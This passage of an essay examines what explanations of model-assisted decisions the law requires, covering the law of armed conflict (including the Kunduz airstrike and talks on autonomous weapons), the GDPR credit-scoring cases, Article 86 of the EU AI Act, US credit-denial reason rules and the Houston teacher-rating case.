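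Preece and Cerutti apply the scheme to a coalition force watching a marketplace through security cameras. The software detects what looks like violence, then retrieves sound recordings of rhythmic chanting, and somebody with local knowledge recognises a harmless dance. The first layer would show which movements set off the alarm. If software had inferred that the scene was a dance, the second layer would give the grounds for that inference. The third would show that the system had evaluated both harmless and aggressive possibilities.

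Two of these labels can mislead a lawyer. "Traceability" usually means keeping records from which someone can reconstruct a decision, but here it means a link to the model's internals. "Justification" here concerns the system's inference, so a good argument that the software was right to detect violence would not show that soldiers were right to shoot. If they had fired on the dancers, the explanation object could help investigators understand the alarm, but not find out who gave the order or what that person believed. The marketplace case is imagined, so it is not evidence that people decide better with layered explanations.

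### The double-standard objection

These demands may hold machines to a higher standard than people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that human decision-making is opaque too. Loan officers form an impression of an applicant in the first few seconds, partly from clothes and grooming. Judges sometimes decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it, and research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects them about as much as it affects jurors. A judge can report how much weight each factor received but not how their brain arrived at those weights. Appeals are a limited remedy because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's discretionary decisions or assessment of a witness.

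Experiments on "choice blindness" support the idea that people can rationalise their choices afterwards. Psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch, and they sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Zerilli and colleagues do not oppose a right to explanation, but they want explanations of machine decisions to resemble the reasons people give each other, which mention a few important factors and leave out the mechanism. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues think the amount of explanation people demand should depend on what is at stake, for human and machine deciders alike. They allow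 one likely exception. If machines could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators could reasonably hold them to a higher standard.

One reply is that a board can cross-examine an officer with questions that nobody foresaw, such as whether they had noticed the date of the listing. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that an AI system would need more training data to refine its explanation in response to a question about something its developers never measured, such as age. But investigators can remove the listing, rerun the model and see whether the flag disappears, which they cannot do with an officer's decision.

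Another reply is that people, unlike machines, can be punished. Zerilli and colleagues answer that sanctions exist because people have motives that can lead them astray, and that a machine has no such motives and so needs no sanctions. This addresses deterrence but not accountability. A model with no bad motives can still flag a house because of an outdated entry, and somebody must then answer for the deaths. But the need for accountability is a better reason to examine the people around the model than to demand more detail about its calculations.

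Stating a reason also commits people to it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note that a reason usually invokes a rule broader than the case at hand. If the officer says "I strike listed buildings only when the photographs are less than a week old", the board can check this against the officer's other strikes, and superiors can hold the officer to it in future. The choice-blindness experiments also offer some evidence of this commitment, because people who had defended the switched photograph tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. A post-hoc explanation normally has no such effect on the model. If the explanation wrongly gives the vehicle sightings as the cause, the model will still flag buildings because of their listings.

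In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that AI may be as transparent as people but argues that it is opaque in a different way. Hidden human processes vary little from person to person, and people have long experience of them. AI systems change quickly and differ from one another, so they may discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for. This is a reason for extra caution with a new model, but extensive testing might address the concern as well as an explanation would.

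Lazar's reply is the strongest because it doesn't depend on people knowing why they decided as they did. An institution can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, who had authority, and whether it treated like cases alike. A court can demand all of this from a human decision-maker without settling what they were thinking, and it can demand the same from an organisation that uses a model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reach a similar position with a different argument. They recommend that, for now, AI systems should provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a human, so that nobody can use a machine to avoid accountability.

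### Five tests for an explanation

These arguments suggest five tests for an explanation of a decision that relied on a model. None of the works discussed here sets out all five, and no statute contains them in this form.

1. Is the explanation faithful? Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose a way to measure this. If *f* is the model and *e* is the rule offered as its explanation, then *e*(*x*′) should equal *f*(*x*′) for every input *x*′ close to the actual case *x*. Investigators can change one input at a time and count the disagreements. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) includes a simpler question, whether the explanation comes from the model that made the decision or from a substitute. "Vehicle sightings caused the flag" fails this test.

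2. Does it answer the question the rule asks? Pamuk's distinction is the source here: a justification appeals to a norm, and a causal explanation does not. "The building was listed" explains the flag but does not establish that the building was a lawful target. For other rules a cause may be what matters. If the question is whether race affected a loan decision, changing only the applicant's race and rerunning the model may be enough to show that it did.

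3. Can an opponent check it? Wasserman Rozen and colleagues stress that the person affected and the organisation that decided usually want different things, and that the organisation can manipulate some kinds of explanation. The owner of the building, or an independent expert acting for them, would need enough access to rerun the model.

4. Does it cover the whole chain of decision? Lazar asks for an audit trail and an account of what each person contributed. In the toy example, that means everyone from the clerks who kept the database to the officer.

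5. Does it reflect what people knew at the time? Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that AI systems do not automatically store information about their decisions, so developers have to arrange for it in advance. Suppose a clerk corrects the database the morning after the strike. An investigator who reruns the model that afternoon will get a score of 0.1 and no flag, although the officer saw 0.7.

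## Why a state or commander must be able to justify a strike afterwards

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, gives commanders and states duties, most of which depend on what someone knew, expected or could have checked before an attack. Investigators need to reconstruct those facts to tell whether the army followed the law, though no treaty obliges an officer to explain a strike to the people it harmed. Many of the duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States is not a party, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

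### What each duty requires in an account

The duty of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and their property. Under the Protocol, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An officer who struck the building with the out-of-date listing would therefore have to say what they believed the enemy was doing there that night and what evidence they had for that belief.

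The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a house or school as civilian if they are unsure whether it is in military use, and to treat a person as civilian if that person's status is in doubt. It doesn't express doubt as a percentage. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. In the toy model, a score of 0.7 means that three in ten such buildings were not in military use, which looks like substantial doubt if the officer has nothing else to go on. The committee that set the threshold at 0.6 made a legal judgement, perhaps without realising it, and an officer who relied on the flag must explain what removed the remaining doubt.

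The duty to take feasible precautions requires attackers, before firing, to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An account of the strike therefore has to cover precautions the officer did not take, including, for example, whether a drone was free to watch the building for an hour and whether the enemy would have escaped in that time. An explanation of the model's score does not provide this information.

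Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm a commander should expect is excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates. A justification therefore needs both estimates, the evidence for each, and the reasoning that compared them. The toy model estimates neither casualties nor military advantage. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and van Engers, 2021), a study of opaque AI under the law of armed conflict, stresses that the law does not penalise commanders for accidents, bad luck or reasonable mistakes, so a court cannot judge proportionality by counting the dead. An officer who wrongly believes that a building holds no civilians will think almost any strike on it proportionate, so the same false belief can defeat both the rule against targeting civilians and the proportionality rule.

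Long before a strike, Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The account at this stage describes the system in general, covering the conditions in which people tested it, how often it failed, and what limits the reviewers set. Kwik and van Engers explain that a weapon is unlawful in itself if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target, as the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found was true of the Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb. The law does not demand perfect accuracy, and one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. But testers cannot list every situation in which an opaque model might fail, and battlefield conditions may differ from the training data.

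Reviewers can approve a system on conditions, for instance that nobody uses it on listings more than a month old. The reviewers' findings help only if they reach the people in the field. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. Kwik and van Engers attribute this partly to designers who gave too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses, so operators didn't know about them. In their view, a commander needs to know how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand, but not how the algorithm works inside. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support software, so an army might review the toy model when it guides a munition but not when it fills a target list.

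After a suspected violation, states must investigate, act to prevent a repetition and, for the gravest breaches, try the people responsible. Preventing a repetition depends most on a technical explanation. If a board of inquiry learns that an old listing caused the model to flag a target, the army can check every other listing of that age before the next night's strikes. An inquiry that finds only that the model made an error may leave the same fault in every copy of the program. Some munitions destroy their own computers on impact, so the army has to keep the evidence elsewhere.

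Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior knew about them, or had information that should have made them clear, and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. The account must show which reports reached the superior and what the superior did about them. A program cannot commit a crime, so this doctrine does not make a commander liable merely because a weapon selected the wrong target.

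Prosecutors who charge the officer personally must prove the officer's state of mind. The Protocol makes it a grave breach to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian losses. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a similar crime but requires the losses to be clearly excessive. An honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required knowledge, even if a more careful officer would not have made it.

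State responsibility is easier to establish in one respect, because usually nobody has to prove what a particular soldier intended. A state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they act against orders, and it owes reparation if a strike broke a rule. But the claimant still has to show that the strike broke a rule, and the rules on targeting allow for reasonable mistakes.

### The information available at the time

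General Lothar Rendulic commanded German forces in northern Norway in late 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army, so he had the inhabitants of Finnmark evacuated and their houses destroyed, but the Soviet troops did not pursue him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948, although it convicted him on others. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might not have been necessary. But they considered the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic, and held that he could honestly have thought the destruction was urgent.

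The Yugoslav tribunal set a more objective test in 2003, when it tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Under this test, a commander who ignores a report on his desk cannot use his failure to read it as a defence.

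Investigators therefore need to know what the officer's screen showed, which version of the model ran, and what inputs it used. Suppose the program used the age of a listing in its calculation but did not display that age. An explanation that cites the age would be faithful to the model, but it would give the court information that the officer never saw.

The available information can also include facts about the model. Suppose the army's tests had found that half of the listings more than a year old were wrong. If instructors had taught this to every officer, it would be unreasonable for the officer to ignore a listing's date. But if the test report had stayed in a contractor's archive, the officer might have a good defence, and the army would have to explain why it had not warned its officers.

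### The Kunduz airstrike

On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in a river, about seven kilometres from a German base. The base commander, Colonel Georg Klein, had received warnings that insurgents planned to attack the base with vehicles full of explosives. An Afghan informant told Klein's staff by telephone that everyone around the tankers was an insurgent. Klein had his staff check this with the informant at least seven times. Infrared video from aircraft matched the informant's description of the scene, but it showed people only as dots, so it could not be used to identify them.

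To get air support, Klein falsely reported that his troops were in contact with the enemy. The pilots of two American F-15s suggested flying low over the site to scatter the crowd, but Klein declined. Shortly before two in the morning, the pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs. Many of the dead were villagers who had come to collect fuel. Nobody has established how many people died, and estimates range from 14 to 142. Germany later paid $5,000 for each of 91 dead and 11 injured people, without admitting liability.

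Germany's federal prosecutor investigated Klein and closed the case in April 2010. The main question was what Klein had believed, because German law punishes a disproportionate attack as a war crime only if the attacker was certain that it would cause excessive civilian harm. The prosecutor concluded that Klein had been convinced that only insurgents were present. The prosecutor also considered whether Klein could have checked further, and found that he had no other practicable means of reconnaissance in the time available.

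Abdul Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not properly investigated the strike that killed his two sons, aged 12 and 8. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the Court held that the right to life obliged Germany to investigate even though the deaths had occurred in Afghanistan, partly because Germany had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its soldiers there. The judges unanimously found the investigation adequate. Hanan had not asked them to decide whether the strike was lawful, and they did not rule on it.

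The recordings mattered a great deal because a suspect has every reason to say he believed there were no civilians, which makes his statement weak evidence. The Court noted that the radio traffic with the pilots and the aircraft's thermal images supported the prosecutor's findings, and that nobody could have manipulated the recordings afterwards. They let investigators check Klein's account of the night against something other than his memory, though they did not explain why the informant was wrong.

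### A score in place of the informant

Suppose Klein had relied on a model instead of an informant. The model takes in the infrared video and local phone data and displays a 0.9 probability that no civilians are present. Klein's staff query it seven times and get the same answer each time.

| Question about the informant | Question about the model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What did he say, and when? | What did the screen show, and when? | A log of outputs and displays |
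| How did he know? | Which inputs produced the score? | The inputs, the model version and a faithful explanation |
| Had he been right before? | How often was it wrong about crowds at night? | Test results for similar conditions |
| Whom did he count as an insurgent? | Whom did its developers label as civilians? | The labelling instructions and training data |
| Could he have been lying? | Could the enemy have fooled it? | Tests against deception |
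| Did Klein believe him? | What did Klein take 0.9 to mean? | Klein's testimony, training records and the radio traffic |

Good records would make some of these questions easier to answer than they were in 2009. Investigators could rerun the model without the phone data and see whether the score changed, which they can't do with an informant's judgement. Without records, they could still ask an informant what he or she remembered, but if the army kept no copy of the model's inputs, they could not even confirm that the model had produced the score.

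If each of the seven checks were independent and wrong one time in ten, the chance of all seven being wrong would be one in ten million. But an ordinary model that receives the same video seven times will normally give the same answer each time, so the chance of error stays at one in ten. Even fresh video helps little if the model makes the same mistake about every crowd at night. An informant who only repeats himself adds no more than the model does, but he could at least go back and ask someone else. A board would need to know whether Klein understood this about the model, because if he didn't, he might honestly have believed that he had checked thoroughly.

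A score might also make it harder to claim certainty. The informant said that only insurgents were there, and a listener can believe that, but a score of 0.9 leaves a one-in-ten chance that civilians are present. Klein would then have had to explain why he bombed despite a doubt shown on his screen, and the question of proportionality, which his belief had largely removed, would have been open again. The criminal case might have ended the same way, since a one-in-ten chance that civilians are present is far from certainty that they are, but he would have needed to give a much better account of his precautions.

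### The argument that nobody would be guilty

Kwik and van Engers are concerned with weapons whose failures nobody can explain. Their argument that such weapons leave a gap in responsibility runs roughly as follows:

1. Criminal guilt normally requires that the accused foresaw the harm, or at least a risk of it.
2. If nobody understands how a system works, its users, and perhaps its designers, cannot foresee its failures.
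3. When it fails, investigators cannot tell whether the cause was the user's instructions, the surroundings, an enemy's action or some combination, so they cannot trace the harm to anyone's choice.
4. An opaque weapon could therefore do what would be a war crime if a person did it deliberately, and nobody would be guilty.

The American criminal case against Michael Coscia, a trader whose algorithm placed false orders to manipulate a market, illustrates the problem of intent. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that would do this. If he had told a learning system only to maximise profit, and it had learned this tactic by itself, a prosecutor would have struggled to prove intent. Causation can also be hard to establish. If a gust of wind blows a missile into an apartment block, most legal systems treat the person who launched it as having caused the deaths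 only if a reasonable person could have foreseen the result.

Kwik and van Engers infer that a state arguably cannot use fully opaque weapons lawfully, because it could not investigate, correct and punish as the law requires. They recommend building in interpretability during development, even if this reduces performance somewhat.

The second step is too strong, because an army can know how often a system fails without knowing why. If three in ten flags are wrong, as with the toy model's 0.7 scores, and the errors are independent, an army that strikes ten flagged buildings has a 97% chance of hitting at least one that is not in military use. The committee that approved the threshold could have worked this out beforehand, even if the scores had come from a neural network that nobody could interpret. An opaque system's failures can therefore be foreseeable, though this does not prove that anyone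 knew a particular house was civilian, which a murder or war-crimes charge may require.

A further objection is that using a weapon without knowing when it fails can be reckless. In Galić's case, the Yugoslav tribunal held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, though not merely negligently. Kwik and van Engers answer that a user who operates in complete obscurity is not aware of a risk, but an officer who knows that nobody has tested a weapon is aware that it may not work. A stronger reply to the objection is that courts differ on how much awareness they require. The Rome Statute generally requires the accused to know that the harm "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An early ICC decision accepted that consciously running a risk could be enough, but later chambers rejected this.

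Recklessness also does not cover an army that tested a weapon properly, trained its officers and suffered a rare failure anyway. Perhaps nobody is guilty then, but the same is true when a well-tested missile has a faulty fin. It is more troubling if an army can escape blame by not testing, or by not telling its officers what the tests found. Courts could partly prevent this by treating deliberate ignorance as recklessness. Investigators would then need records of the testing more than an explanation of the final output.

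State responsibility avoids the problem of intent, but it does not guarantee victims compensation. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims for damages against Germany by relatives of people killed at Kunduz. It held that the country's rules on state liability did not apply to combat abroad and that, even if they did, Klein had not breached his duties. If a reasonable mistake is not a breach, proving that the state controlled the aircraft is not enough to win damages.

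The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" as a remedy. A tort is a civil wrong for which the person responsible must pay compensation. In a 2016 article, Crootof argued that autonomous weapons may commit serious violations of the law of armed conflict without any individual acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be liable for those violations. Crootof's 2022 article goes further, proposing an international system in which states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. Victims of a reasonable mistake would then no longer go without compensation.

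Under the broader proposal, a family would have to show that the state's strike destroyed their home, but not why the model flagged it. This would considerably help people who have no access to the software. Kwik and van Engers report that several writers reject strict liability (liability without proof of fault) in a military context on legal, philosophical and economic grounds. Their objection is strongest against punishing a soldier without fault, which Crootof does not propose. A more serious problem is that no system of war torts exists, and states would have to agree to create one. Payment alone would also leave the cause of the error unknown. A state that had to pay for every mistake would have a financial reason to look for the cause, but a rich state might prefer to pay and keep the records closed.

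### Explainability in American policy and the Geneva talks

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, including that its systems should be "traceable". This means that relevant personnel should understand the technology well enough for their role, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. In the toy example, the principle would help a court learn how the developers fitted the scores, but would not by itself guarantee a record of the score the officer saw. The 2023 version of the department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons incorporates the five principles and requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The Xinhua reporter Tan Jingjing (2026) wrote that the government had published no new version by late September.

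The UN expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) dropped and later restored wording on explanation in its draft text. A 2025 briefing by the campaign group Article 36 lists "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" among the elements of the draft at the time. By December 2025, the draft no longer mentioned traceability or explainability. It called for understandable interfaces and for effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked states to restore the missing concepts, and that summer's drafts included them again.

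The ICRC urged states to keep all four requirements. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) connects them to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, on the grounds that users who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do cannot limit its effects as the law requires. This supports predictability more directly than explainability, since thorough testing may let users anticipate a weapon's effects without being able to explain them. The case for traceability and explainability rests more on the duty to investigate.

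The ICRC also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can stop being military objectives before the weapon strikes, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The apartment building with the stale listing was likewise a military objective only while soldiers used it. Under the proposed rule, an army could not let an autonomous weapon attack such a building, so it would have fewer of these strikes to explain.

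Yu (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that American and Russian diplomats reworked the summer's text during the final 15 hours of talks in September and deleted the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. They also removed a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript, Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia maintained that existing law was sufficient and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

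The same disagreement decided the Review Conference in November. JURIST reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference works by consensus. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, at around two in the morning on the last night delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The new mandate therefore does not commit states to any requirement of explainability.

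It also covers only autonomous weapons. The ICRC event page *AI in Military Decision Making* notes that the organization made 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems in 2025, but these do not bind states. If a model had advised Colonel Klein at Kunduz, none of the Geneva drafts would have applied, because he would still have made the decision. Investigators would have had to rely on the older duties and whatever records his army had kept.

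## What courts and statutes require when a model decides about a person

In the European Union, a person refused a loan by an automated model has a right to an explanation. The law of armed conflict gives no such right to a family whose house an army bombs by mistake. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation, until two cases about credit scores settled most of the argument.

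### SCHUFA and the question of who decided

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender turned down a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to say which factors it used or how much each counted because it considered them trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

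The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw a gap in this arrangement. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the score. The lender would owe her one but couldn't provide it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons.

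An organisation must therefore still explain a refusal issued by a clerk if the clerk routinely follows the score. It is unclear whether "draws strongly" covers harder cases, such as a bank whose staff overrule one score in five.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian woman, CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit was very good.

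The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain CK's score. The agency challenged the order in court, lost in October 2019, and still told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK sued again. The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the agency should disclose: the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data would have received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

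The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges answered that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used and the reasons for the decision before she contests it. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

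The agency could not meet this duty by sending CK a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. An expert could use a fifty-term formula to reproduce the score, but CK still wouldn't know what had counted against her. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and it is easy to understand. The agency might say, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

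It is harder for CK to tell whether the statement is true. The Vienna court had pointed out that the right would be useless if a company could satisfy it with false information. The Court of Justice replied that CK could check her own data under a separate part of the same article, and that the agency had to explain why the good score it sent her differed from the one behind the refusal. The Court did not require the agency to give her the list of other scores. CK is therefore entitled to a faithful explanation, but she depends on an authority or a court to establish whether she has received one.

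A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that a state cannot decide the outcome in advance. Under this procedure, secrecy does not prevent the judge from seeing the information, but a judge who receives the weights of a large neural network will need an expert as much as CK did.

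Austrian courts have since narrowed the right. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, decided a case in which a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court had held that the credit agency must explain the score, because companies that buy such scores rely on them when they choose which customers may pay by invoice or in instalments. The supreme administrative court annulled that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made an automated decision about the man, or how it had affected him, and the mere possibility of such a decision was not enough. This is a reasonable reading of the right, which applies to decisions, but it makes things difficult for people who suspect that a score harmed them and need the company's information to prove it.

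The law may also change. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a second right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help (*Article 86*, current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

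Article 86 applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list covers uses in areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The article is subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. CK would therefore still rely on the GDPR.

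Suppose a caseworker reads a risk score and then refuses someone a benefit. If the caseworker really weighed the score against other evidence, the GDPR right may not apply, because the decision was not solely automated and did not draw strongly on the score. Article 86 would still apply, and the agency would have to explain what the score contributed and what else mattered, which is more than an account of the model alone. According to Kowalski, under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so an agency could not avoid the duty by adding a reviewer.

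The phrase "main elements" is vague, and Article 86 does not specify what the person should be able to do with the explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That reading would bring Article 86 close to the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, but BEUC's view is not binding.

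It is hard to say when the right begins. The Act originally set a general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying parts of it in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted the amendments in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), postpones three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

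But the postponed sections include the rule that makes a system high-risk. An organisation can therefore argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 cannot apply to any system before then. A claimant could answer that the article refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. The organisation's reading seems stronger, because the annex lists the uses while the postponed rule gives the list its legal effect.

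The delay matters even on the claimant's reading. Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the organisation using the system, but that organisation often bought the system and may not know how it works. The postponed rules include the developer's duty to give users the information they need to interpret the output. Until that duty applies, an employer or welfare office could, like OQ's lender, owe an explanation that only its supplier can give.

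Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended transitional rule, if a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If a ministry scores an applicant in 2028 with a program it bought in 2025 and never redesigned, the applicant may have no right under Article 86.

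### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. This exclusion is in Article 2(3), which the 2026 amendments to other paragraphs of Article 2 left unchanged. If an army lends its building-flagging model to the city police, who use it to choose houses to search, the model is no longer used exclusively for those purposes, so the Act covers the police's use but still not the army's.

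The legislators explained in the Act's preamble that international law is the more suitable framework for AI systems used with lethal force. International law gives the people harmed no right to an explanation, so the Act's exclusion of these systems leaves them without that right under any rule.

The GDPR does not cover national security, and a separate directive governs personal data in policing and criminal justice without giving people an equivalent right to learn the logic of a decision. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice nevertheless limited how states may screen air passengers' data for links to terrorism and serious crime. It held that the directive permitting this screening does not allow authorities to use self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. One reason was that an opaque system might make it impossible to understand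 why it had picked out a given passenger, who could then not challenge the result effectively in court.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but it has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender denies the application, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender may not just say that the applicant's score was too low.

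Under the official commentary on Regulation B, when a scoring system made the decision, the reasons the lender gives must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender must disclose them even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

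It then offers two methods for picking the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons. In an invented example, the pass mark is 58 points and the applicant scored 45.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
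|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 19 | 21 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant fell furthest short on time in the job (8 points). Compared with all applicants, the largest shortfall was in income (15 points). The lender may lawfully give either as the main reason, and both are faithful to the scoring system. They answer different questions because each method assumes a different foil, Miller's term for the outcome the questioner expected instead. The applicant cannot learn from either reason what would have been enough. Eight more points for time in the job would have brought the total to 53, still a refusal, while an average income would have brought it to 60.

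This example is simple because the points add up. An opaque model has no points to compare, so the lender needs another way to find the reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rules for many lenders, issued a circular stating that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender cannot defend itself by claiming that it does not understand its own method. The circular added that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check that these are accurate, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. It does not settle whether common post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP would satisfy the rule.

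A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against picking the nearest item from the regulator's sample list of reasons. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of their spending, for example, "purchasing history" is probably too general, and the lender should say what kind of spending counted against the customer.

The Bureau has since retreated from issuing guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. Circulars only state how a regulator reads the law. The duty to give specific reasons remains in the Act and in Regulation B with or without the circulars, and a lender who relies on an opaque model can still be sued for giving the wrong reasons.

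### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

When the decision-maker is a public body, the US Constitution may require more than a list of reasons. The Houston school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to rate its teachers. The system compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with that of pupils elsewhere in Texas, and the district used low ratings as a ground for dismissal. The software company SAS calculated the ratings and treated its source code and methods as trade secrets. The district did not check the results or pay anyone else to check them.

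In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered whether teachers rated by a company's model received due process, the fair procedure the Constitution guarantees before the state takes away someone's job. A teacher facing dismissal must be told the grounds in enough detail to show that they are mistaken. The teachers' expert testified that nobody could check a rating without the company's equations, code and assumptions, and the district did not contradict this. The judge noted that a typing mistake or a bug in the code could make a rating wrong. Errors were also hard to correct because, according to the district, recalculating one teacher's rating could change everybody else's.

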